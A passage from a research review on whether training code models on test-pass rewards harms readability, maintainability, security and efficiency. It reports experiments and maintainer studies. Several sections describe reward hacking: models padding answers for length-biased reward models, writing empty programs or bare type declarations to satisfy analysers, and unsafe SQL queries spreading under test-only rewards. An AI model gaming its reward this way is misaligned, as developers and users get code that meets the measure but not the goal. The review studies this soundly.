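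Developers who are about to put code into their own project have more reason to care how it reads. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' choices inside a code editor. Its extension shows two completions in random order, and the developer accepts one or keeps typing. Over three months it gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The median vote took seven seconds, which is long enough to notice a bad name or code that clashes with the lines around it, but probably too short to consider how easy the code will be to change later.

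The resulting ranking of ten models barely correlated with three test benchmarks (−0.15 to 0.10), but it had a correlation of 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers in conversation. With only ten models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33 when there is no true relation, so these figures are rough. Taken at face value, they suggest that developers' choices carry information that test scores lack.

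Copilot Arena's rankings may differ from those of contest-style benchmarks because developers were doing different work, not because they preferred readable code. Only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena was algorithm design, the staple of contest-style benchmarks. Chi and colleagues compared pairs of models on algorithm problems and on front-end or back-end work, and the win rate changed substantially in 28 of 90 comparisons. Switching between Python and other languages changed it substantially in only six. A completion with a small mistake can also be useful to a developer who fixes it, yet it would fail a test. Chi and colleagues did not ask voters for their reasons.

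### Explanations and length

A rater usually judges the whole answer, including the text around the code. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a model that was trained on preference labels from another AI and learned to wrap its code in explanations. Its pass rate on HumanEval fell to nearly zero because the benchmark requires bare code, but people who rated its answers to coding questions were not much less satisfied than before.

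Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward in each range before and after training. Any gain within a range could not come from writing longer answers. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer's length came to a target number of tokens.

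| Training data | Average length, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human ratings | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, Stack Exchange votes | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation, machine-made labels | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates measure how often a simulated panel of language models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Rewarding length alone did about as well as using the learned reward in all three settings. The panel may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the length-trained model won more often with shorter answers than a method that simply picked the longest of eight answers from the original model. On the general questions, the length-trained model won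 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest answer won 48% with an average of 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

They traced the problem to the reward models, whose scores followed length closely even though the raw preferences leaned only slightly toward longer answers. When they balanced the general-question pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

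About half of the gain on the technical questions, which are the closest to programming, was unrelated to length. However, the original model's answers were already near the length limit, so they had little room to grow. All the experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, reports a similar problem with code. Models that judge front-end code by reading it can be gamed through length, while judges that operate the finished page in a browser are harder to game this way.

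A reward that rises with length favours useful explanations above the code, as well as comments that repeat each line and checks for impossible inputs.

### What code reward models learn

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 50 reward models on roughly 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. The two programs in each pair differ mainly in one respect, such as correctness, speed or security. For readability and maintainability, it used 1,499 pairs, nearly all from GitHub commits in which a programmer had improved the style of existing code. A reward model is right if it scores the improved version higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

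| Reward model | Trained on | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B | General preferences | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron, 70B | General preferences | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | Test results | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | Test results | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| Themis-RM, 8B | Code preferences by criterion | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis-RM, 32B | Code preferences by criterion | 94.3% | 87.6% |

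The Skywork reward model picks the tidier version three times out of four, so training against its scores would on average push a model toward tidier code. Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for judging qualities such as efficiency and security, where many are close to guessing, but that verdict is too harsh for readability. The 12-point gap between correctness and readability still shows that correctness is the stronger signal.

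NVIDIA's Nemotron has a gap of 23 points. Its name and base model suggest it is the reward model Wang and colleagues trained on their ratings. If so, telling raters to look for comments and established style did not produce a reward model that reliably recognises more readable code.

Better training data can help models judge code. Paul and colleagues trained their own models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, most of them labelled with the criterion on which one version was better, and their smallest models beat much larger general ones. The test somewhat favours their models, because the training pairs and many of the test pairs came from the same method of mining commits, though the training pairs came from different repositories and earlier dates. They also found that a model trained only on correctness pairs did better on the other criteria than models trained on those criteria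 did on correctness. They think this is because programmers often improve the style or speed of code in the same commit as its behaviour.

### Test results recast as preferences

That overlap may help explain why CodeScaler scored 73.5% on readability without being trained to judge it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues collected programs that a model wrote while it was training on contest problems. They used programs that passed every test as preferred answers and programs that failed any test as rejected ones. They also added some rejected answers that solved a different problem. They never paired two passing programs, so the clear postage program would never have been compared with the muddled one.

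Like the reward model that DeepSeek trained on test results, CodeScaler scores a program from its text, so it would favour whichever style, messy or clean, looks more like code that tends to pass. In the earlier example, messy code passed 60% of the time and clean code 50%. A reward model with only style as input would learn to score messy code higher by ln((0.6/0.4)/(0.5/0.5)), which is again 0.41. This push would be as strong as the one from raters who chose the clear program 60% of the time, but in the opposite direction. The more accurately a reward model predicts whether a program works, the less it relies on style and the smaller this push becomes.

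A reward model of this kind therefore mostly reproduces the test signal, with a side effect on style that could help or harm. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues did remove the influence of surrounding prose by scoring only the code block and giving a reward of 0 if it was not valid Python.

Their comparisons also show why developers would choose tests over general preferences. With CodeScaler's scores as the reward, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.6% on the four benchmarks, slightly above its 37.0% with test rewards. With Skywork's scores as the only reward, it reached just 29.3%. Of the off-the-shelf reward models they tried, Skywork's was better at judging readability but less effective for training a model to write correct code.

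### How much there was to lose

People can recognise code that is easier to work with when asked to. In the over-editing study, the blinded developers' majority view of which fix was easier to review usually matched the measure of edit size. Blinded experts also preferred the code from Robeyns and Aitchison's models trained with a quality reward. Raters for ordinary preference data instead judged which answer was better overall, usually for a short, self-contained request, and none of them had to extend the code later.

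Under those conditions, raters can reward visible signs of tidiness much more easily than good structure. A model can add comments to any program, and a rater told to look for comments will notice them. Dividing a program into sensible parts takes more skill and helps only when someone changes the program. Ye and colleagues found that redundant comments outnumbered missing ones in the models' less readable code. One would expect this pattern from such ratings, although imitation of heavily commented code could also produce it.

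The move to test rewards therefore probably did little harm to modularity or maintainability, because preference ratings had rewarded them only weakly. It may have done more harm to naming, layout and explanation, where Skywork's 75% suggests a real but modest signal. Preference training also had not taught the 2024 models in the over-editing study to avoid unnecessary edits. None of these studies measured the readability of a model's code before and after preference training, so the size of the loss has to be inferred.

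A model may also keep its habits from preference training after training switches to test rewards. But if untidy code happens to pass more often, no preference reward remains to counter the shift toward it.

Some model developers are bringing back human feedback in a different form. The Qwen team now trains on feedback from people using its coding agents, including replies that tell the agent to revert a change, and reports gains on five internal benchmarks, the largest quoted being 13.3 percentage points. These users are working on their own projects, so they have more reason than paid raters to object to a sprawling edit. But they give this feedback during the conversation, too early to reflect problems that appear only when somebody has to maintain the code.

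## Training experiments with and without a quality reward

Several research teams have trained copies of one model with different rewards, which avoids most of the uncertainty in comparing finished models. Most of them compare a copy trained with a quality reward to a copy trained on tests alone, which helps test the claim that test rewards neglect quality. Few also report how the model did before training, which is needed to test the claim that quality declines.

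### An analyser's score in the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison used GRPO, with and without a quality reward, to train three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B). They found standard benchmark problems too simple to show differences in quality, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones and used 200 of them. Each problem comes with tests and a deliberately poor program for the model to improve. One program adds up the priorities of a list of tasks, but also runs every category name through a cryptographic hash and writes each step to a log file.

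The quality reward comes from an analyser that combines existing tools, such as Pylint and a type checker, with the researchers' own checks. It gives each finding a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and turns the total weight *W* into a score:

$$r_{\text{quality}}=\frac{1}{1+W}$$

One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, cuts the score from 1 to 0.5. The full reward is

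$$r=0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where the format term checks that the answer contains one well-formed block of code and the correctness term is the share of hidden tests passed. The table gives the final scores on problems held out of training.

| Model | Quality, no quality reward | Quality, with quality reward | Tests passed, no quality reward | Tests passed, with quality reward |
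|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

All three models scored higher on quality when trained with the quality reward. Correctness rose for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and fell for OLMo. Under the reward's weights, OLMo's quality gain outweighed its correctness loss, since the gain added 0.5 × 0.073 ≈ 0.037 to the reward and the loss subtracted 0.3 × 0.088 ≈ 0.026.

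The same analyser supplied both the reward and these scores, so the models might only have learned to satisfy its rules. To check, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people unlabelled pairs of Qwen's solutions in random order and asked them to pick the higher-quality one. Participants chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

In one published example, the code written by the model trained without the quality reward imports a mathematics library it never uses, and it skips out-of-range list positions by catching the error. The quality-trained model's version drops the import, declares its types and returns early if the list is empty. But another program from a quality-trained model computes a hash it never uses, and a third declares that it returns a whole number but sometimes returns the text "Overflow". Some of this clutter probably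 came from the poor starting programs, so the reward may have taught the models to tidy up given code as much as to write tidy code themselves.

All these scores come from the end of training, and there are no scores for the untrained models to compare them with. Robeyns and Aitchison plot Qwen's quality during training but comment only on the quality-trained model's 10% improvement. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pass-or-fail rewards neglect quality, but leaves open whether they make it decline.

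### Safe queries and declared types

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with the PPO algorithm, using a reward for tests, quality or both. The test reward is the share of tests the code passes, and the quality reward is 1 if an analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise. They also scored the untrained model.

They used three sets of tasks. The SafeSQL tasks are to write programs that look up records in a database, and an analyser checks them for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into an input field. The first line below pastes the user's text into the query, so the database may run such a command. The second line sends the text separately, so the database treats it as plain data.

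```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT id FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room_type}'")
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room_type,))
```

Both lines find the same rooms for ordinary input, so ordinary tests reward them equally. Programmers usually call SQL injection a security fault, but it is also a robustness failure, because the harmful input is one the author did not list. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 other kinds of security fault. APPS+ consists of algorithmic problems whose solutions are checked with the Python type checker.

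| Tasks | Model size | Passes all tests: untrained → tests only | No fault found: untrained → tests only | No fault found: tests and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% → 4.7% | 89.4% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% → 8.2% | 100% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% | 100% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8% → 73.2% | 36.0% → 14.0% | 79.9% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0% → 76.8% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 84.8% |
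| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% | 82.9% |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% | 95.6% |
| APPS+ | 3B | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% → 14.6% | 92.7% |
| APPS+ | 7B | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 15.0% | 92.3% |

The SafeSQL rows are direct evidence of a decline in query safety, since they compare the same model on the same 85 test tasks before and after training that rewarded only passing tests. Before this training, the 7B model passed 55 tasks, 50 of them with safe queries. Afterward it passed 74, only three of them with safe queries.

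Differences in the starting pass rates cannot explain this fall. In the untrained 7B model, 50 of the 75 safe programs and five of the ten unsafe ones passed, so safe queries had no disadvantage. Under the earlier formula for the KL-penalised optimum, about 91% of the trained model's passing programs (50 of 55) would have been safe, but only 4% were. Unsafe queries also added little reward, since the model trained on both tests and quality passed 73 of the 85 tasks with only safe queries, at most one fewer than the tests-only model.

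The models seem to have improved more easily with queries that had values pasted in. One possible reason is that Yao and colleagues give a reward of −1 to a program that crashes, and a query with placeholders crashes if the number of values does not match the number of placeholders. This is a guess, but random drift is a poor alternative explanation because all three model sizes moved the same way. The analyser also tends to flag too much, so some flagged queries may have been harmless.

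On APPS+, code quality hardly changed when the reward came from tests alone. Among programs that passed their tests, the share the type checker accepted went from 25% to 30% for the smallest model, from 19.7% to 20.3% for the middle one and from 18.3% to 18.2% for the largest. Adding the quality reward raised the largest model's acceptance rate to 92.3%, and it passed exactly as many tasks as the model trained on tests alone. But a model can satisfy the checker largely by declaring types, which takes a few tokens per function and doesn't fix tangled structure. The same checker also produced both the quality reward and the final quality scores.

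Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the analyser in the quality reward with extra security tests. On SafeSQL, between 82% and 89% of the resulting programs were safe, so the collapse came from what the ordinary tests left out, not from using tests as such. The extra tests did less well on the wider range of faults in SecCodePLT+. There, the analyser passed 47% of the 7B model's programs after training with the extra tests, compared with 82.9% when the analyser supplied the reward.

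The model also learned from the two parts of the combined reward at different speeds. In a SafeSQL example from the smallest model, the first program pasted in user input and misread the task. A later version used placeholders but still had the wrong logic, and only the last version was both safe and correct. Quality by this measure was easier to learn than correctness, and the model could have learned it at almost any point in training.

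### Edits during training on tests alone

Measuring code quality repeatedly while a model trains on tests alone would most clearly show any decline. No published experiment appears to have done this for readability or maintainability. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied bug repair and tracked how much code a model changed and whether it left correct programs unchanged.

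The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 5,274 programs, each with a single-line bug, and rewarded it only for passing the tests. The size of the model's edits at first rose and fell with its pass rate, but edits kept growing after the pass rate began to level off. Over the run, the average edit grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. The researchers also periodically asked the model to repair 200 programs that had no bug. It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start of training and 20.5% by the end.

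They repeated the comparison with two larger models, using 1,205 unseen programs with one-line bugs and 1,512 correct programs. Each table cell shows the untrained model's result first, then the result of the model trained on tests alone.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Lines edited | Edited lines that the fix needed | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
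| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

The evidence for decline is mixed. After training on tests alone, all three models made a larger share of unneeded edits and edited correct programs more often, but they also broke fewer of those programs. Total edit size fell in the two smaller models and rose slightly in the largest. Edits grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines on the training problems, but these are evidently not comparable with the test problems, where the untrained 4B model already edited 15.3 lines.

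Zhan and colleagues call rewards based only on tests the root cause of over-editing. Their table contradicts this, because the untrained models already changed 7 to 15 lines to fix one-line bugs. The result for correct programs is stronger, but the training tasks may explain part of it. Every training program had a bug, so leaving the code alone always earned 0, and the model had good reason to assume there was a bug. The researchers also found that adding correct programs to the training tasks made edits more precise.

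The alternative reward adds credit for editing only the lines that a fix needs. The 4B model trained with it fixed as many bugs as the one trained on tests alone, while avoiding much of that model's unnecessary editing. It edited 3.0 lines on average and left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged, although neither model had seen correct programs in training.

### Rewards for speed

Speed is a quality that tests can measure by timing the program. Chambon and colleagues at Meta compared a test reward with rewards that also depend on speed. They counted a generated program only if it was correct and at least as fast as the median human solution to the same contest problem. The table gives the share of attempts that met this standard.

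| Model | Trained on tests alone | Trained on tests and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.1% | 39.6% |
| CWM 32B | 30.7% | 50.4% |

The models trained for speed were about as correct as the others, so training on tests alone missed a large improvement in speed. But the comparison cannot show whether training on tests alone made the models' programs slower, because there is no speed score from before either kind of training.

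Simply adding running time to the reward raised the share of programs that were both correct and as fast as the fastest 30% of human solutions by only 0.6 percentage points, because the timing was too noisy to learn from. When Meta's researchers reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, a program's place among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They had to run the programs on separate machines, write 352,740 slower tests and discard problems on which good and bad solutions took similar times. A quality reward can therefore fail because of poor measurement, even when the quality is easy to define.

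In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 performance problems, each with a plain baseline program and a fast one written by an expert. A program got a reward of 0 if it did not compile, 0.05 if it crashed and 0.10 if it ran but gave a wrong answer. Every correct program got at least 0.15, and more if it closed part of the speed gap between the baseline and the expert's version. GRPO can therefore learn even from a group in which every program fails or every program passes.

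Jing and colleagues also trained copies on correctness alone and on running time alone, and found the full reward more reliable than either. Most of the correct programs from the model trained on the full reward were faster than the baseline. The full reward also raised the share of correct solutions on 306 unseen tasks from 11.1% to 54.6%, and the average share of the gap closed, with failures counted as zero, from 8.1% to 38.6%. Dividing the second measure by the first gives the average for correct programs alone, 73% before training and 71% after. By this calculation, nearly all the gain over the untrained model came from solving more tasks. The comparison is rough because the untrained model solved only about 34 tasks, and those were probably the easiest.

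Some developers already use a reward of this kind. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small general model whose coding training first rewarded the share of tests passed. A second stage added a reward for efficient algorithms, given only to programs that passed every test.

### Linter rewards and correct code

Developers might hesitate to reward quality if they expect that to make programs less correct. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared rewards for two diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a garbled draft instead of writing it from left to right. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of five rewards: test results, a Pylint score, similarity to a reference solution, valid syntax, and a check that the answer contained code at all.

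Pylint worked well as a substitute for tests. One of the models, DiffuCoder, solved 67.1% of HumanEval problems after training on the Pylint score and 53.9% after training on tests. A HumanEval problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed. On LiveCodeBench the difference was small, with 15.5% after training on Pylint and 14.9% after training on tests. Training on Pylint also took about 9% less time per attempt, because the system did not have to run the programs.

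This result reflects the weakness of the test reward in that experiment more than it reflects code quality. Early in training, almost every attempt failed its tests, so the test reward gave the model very little to learn from. A reward that only checked whether the answer contained code led to a HumanEval score of 65.2%, nearly as high as the score with Pylint. Pylint also flags errors such as undefined names, so part of its score measures correctness. Ouyang and colleagues compared the models on correctness, so their comparison doesn't show whether the Pylint-trained copy wrote more readable code.

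Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using tests, a linter and other checks together. The model's score on MBPP rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. They did not train a copy on tests alone for comparison, and they measured the code's correctness rather than its quality.

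Their method does address one weakness of ordinary rewards, which give every token of a program the same reward. It traces each linter finding to the tokens responsible, so an unused import lowers the reward only for the import line. Test results still apply evenly to all the code. In principle, token-level feedback gives a model a much clearer signal about a bad variable name than a single score for the whole program, but Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say they still need experiments to isolate its effect.

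### Gaming a quality reward

Rewarding quality alone encourages a model to write code that contains nothing to criticise. Yao and colleagues' experiments produced empty programs in early runs on security tasks. An analyser finds no unsafe queries in such programs because they contain no queries.

Later runs show that the loss of correctness depends on the model and the task. Trained on quality alone, the 0.5B model satisfied the type checker on 99.8% of APPS+ problems, but the share it solved fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The 7B model satisfied the checker on 94.4%, and the share it solved fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. The larger model could probably add type declarations to working programs, so it had less to gain from writing programs that didn't solve the problem.

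Adding a correctness reward reduces the advantage of writing an empty program, but depending on the weights, a failing program can still earn more than a working one. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, a well-formatted program that fails every test and has no findings earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding, with a weight of 2.5, has a quality score of 1/3.5 ≈ 0.29 and earns only 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A correct and clean program would earn 1, so training can still push a capable model towards better code, but a weak model that seldom writes correct code may learn to write clean programs that fail. That could explain why correctness fell for OLMo, the smallest and least accurate of the three models.

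Other designs prevent failing programs from scoring higher than correct ones. Jing and colleagues set their reward so that the worst correct program scores higher than the best failing one. Zhan and colleagues scale the test reward and the edit reward separately within each group. They calculate that a passing fix keeps its advantage over a failing one as long as the edit reward has a weight below 0.37, and they use a weight of one third.

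Even when a reward protects correctness, a model can still game the quality measure with working code. For example, the model could improve the type checker's score for the shop's muddled postage program just by declaring the types of `w` and `e`. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, an analyser that looks mainly for security faults. Human raters like Robeyns and Aitchison's are harder to game this way because they play no part in the training.

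### Fewer findings in Gemma 4

In October 2026, Kadam fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, and graded them with several measures, some of which were not used in training. Each version went through three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned to imitate solutions that passed their tests and had no analyser findings. The second was preference training on pairs of passing solutions, in which the one with fewer findings counted as better. The third was GRPO with a reward for passing the tests and having no findings.

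Each fine-tuned model made four attempts at a task, and Kadam's system kept the one that did best on the public tests and the analysers. The original model went through the same procedure, to separate the effect of training from the effect of choosing among four attempts. The table gives the results for the 31-billion-parameter version. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is a language model that scores readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a control for length. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and the recent contests took place after the model's training data ended.

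| Method | Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score | HumanEval+ | Recent contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Original model, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Imitation, best of four | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| Preference training, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 | 85.5% | 28.0% |
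| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |

Reinforcement learning cut the findings by a third compared with the original model's best of four attempts, while the judge's score rose by 0.03, well within the margin of error of 0.11. Choosing among four attempts had already raised that score by 0.74 without any training. On the 26-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning also cut findings by about a third, and the judge's score rose from 4.27 to 4.44, a small gain but larger than the margin of error. Changes in cognitive complexity were within the margin of error on both models.

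This judge's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's ratings of 440 programs, which Kadam made without knowing the automated scores. Judge scores often agree less well with people's ratings. Two people also rated the code from reinforcement learning 0.07 points above the best of four, with a margin of about 0.26, when their ratings were pooled across the models. So the models learned to avoid what the analysers flag, but readers noticed little difference.

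Training affected the two models' correctness differently. On HumanEval+, all three kinds of training left the 31-billion version 6 to 9 points below its best of four and the 26-billion version 2 to 6 points above its own. On the recent contests, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error, but that margin is about six points and could hide a modest loss. Kadam thinks the 31-billion version may have seen HumanEval+ problems in its training data, or may have been so close to a perfect score that it had much more room to fall than to rise.

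Kadam did not train a copy on tests alone, so the experiment is evidence about the effects of quality rewards but not of test rewards. Its result is also hard to reconcile with the 78.6% preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found. Model size may explain much of the difference. A 3-billion-parameter model that leaves unused imports in its programs has obvious faults to remove, and readers notice when they are gone. The judge already gave Gemma 4's best of four 4.48 out of 5, and readers apparently gave the remaining findings less weight than the analysers did.

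## Code quality across model generations

Most of the controlled experiments trained small models, while the critics complain mainly about large commercial ones. Developers have relied more on test-reinforced training since 2024, so if the decline claim also holds for the large models, programs that pass their tests should be harder to read, change or trust when a later model writes them.

Average code quality across passing programs can mislead, because better models also solve harder tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model solves 40 easy tasks and writes clean code for 80% of them. A new model solves the same 40 with clean code for 85%, and also solves 40 harder tasks with clean code for 60%. Clean code makes up 72.5% of the new model's passing programs, compared with 80% of the old model's, although the new model did better on the tasks both solved. A fair comparison would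 use only those shared tasks.

Almost everything else about the models also changes between generations. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1 of the company's FrontierCode benchmark, up from 42.0% for its previous model, SWE-1.7. For SWE-2, Cognition moved to a base model with almost three times as many parameters, tripled the number of training environments, tightened its checks on the model's work and changed how it penalises cost. Any of these changes could have raised the score and hidden a harmful effect of test rewards.

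Prompts and agent software also affect the code. When Kadam added quality instructions to a single request, analysers found more maintainability issues in every model's code, while complexity and judges' scores hardly changed. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page *FrontierCode 1.1*, FrontierCode results come from models running inside different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the agent program.

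### Rewards that mix tests with other signals

Comparing model generations would best test the claim that code quality has declined if developers had trained each model mainly on tests, but several developers describe training differently. Cognition trained SWE-1.5 (2025) on a mix of ordinary tests, rubrics and grading by AI agents, according to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*. According to a description republished by WWT, a partner company, the aim was clean, maintainable code, "not just code that passes tests", with fewer of the unnecessary try-catch blocks that Karpathy complained about the same year.

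Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about a model from March 2026. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, succinct and in line with software engineering principles. Cursor adds separate rewards for coding style and communication, and subtracts a penalty for long attempts based on the formula

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt uses, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for an *x* of 3, 4 for an *x* of 8 and 6 for an *x* of 15, so extra work adds less to the penalty the longer the attempt already is. This pushes the model to be quick on easy tasks and leaves it freer to think on hard ones. Tokens the model writes into files, including comments, also count.

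With a style reward, passing programs no longer all get the same reward, so small details of the algorithm matter more. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass and one loses 0.01 for style. Ordinary GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives that program an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only one of the eight to fail. Cursor leaves out the division because it exaggerates small differences among equally correct attempts.

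Cursor also saw readability get worse during training, when the model started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor says it adds further rewards when it notices unwanted behaviour like this. This is first-hand evidence that reinforcement learning can make code harder to read. But tests were only part of the reward, and the length penalty may have contributed if it penalized thinking more than commenting. A comparison of released models would probably not show the problem, because developers try to correct such behaviour before release.

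Reinforcement learning can also work without tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model at Meta with a simple rule that scores how closely its patch matches the human one. This rewards human-like naming and edit size as well as the right fix, but gives less to a correct fix that looks different. Other developers end training with a stage of imitation. According to Cognition, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained a separate expert for each combination of subject and reasoning effort, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

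### Untidy code before test rewards spread

Models wrote untidy code before test rewards became common. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* compared Java programs from Codex, ChatGPT, Gemini Pro and Falcon with reference solutions by textbook authors and by professional programmers on Stack Overflow. On average, the models' programs had 63% more code smells than the reference solutions. The excess was 85% for Codex, 65% for ChatGPT, 62% for Gemini Pro and 42% for Falcon. It was 73% for implementation smells, which concern individual statements and methods, and 21% for design smells, which concern how classes divide up the work. It was also larger on more complex tasks.

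The comparison sets a high bar because other programmers had rated the Stack Overflow answers highly. It also counts smells per solution, so a model that writes less code can look tidier. Smell counts are also rough. In a study the paper cites, two people checked a sample of issues flagged by analysers, and both agreed with the analyser on only 62.7% of them. An excess of 63% is still large. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so untidy code from a recent model does not by itself indicate a decline. Kadam cites a similar result for ChatGPT, in which analysers found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions.

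SonarSource has reported results closer to what the decline claim predicts. In its analysis of Java assignments, summarised by Kadam, a newer model passed more benchmark tests than an older one but made more severe bugs. A related paper by the company found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. SonarSource sells the analyser that produced these figures and gains if customers believe that tests are not enough, and Kadam treats the work as industry literature rather than as evidence about techniques. Better models may also be passing harder assignments whose solutions contain more faults, as in the invented example.

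### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

METR's maintainer study provides better evidence because the projects' own maintainers judged code from successive models. Four maintainers reviewed patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

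The reviewers examined 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were too strict. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues involved.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on the old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files, which helped the models.

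Maintainers do not always agree about what to accept, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. A patch that failed the tests counts as rejected.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). The gap widened by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which is significant only at the 10% level. METR repeated the analysis in several ways, and the results are below with standard errors in brackets.

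| Analysis | Average gap, points | Widening per year, points |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for human patches | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every version, but its widening disappears in scikit-learn, which had two of the four maintainers, and shrinks by more than half without GPT-5. GPT-5 is the only model that the third analysis leaves out. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as good if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

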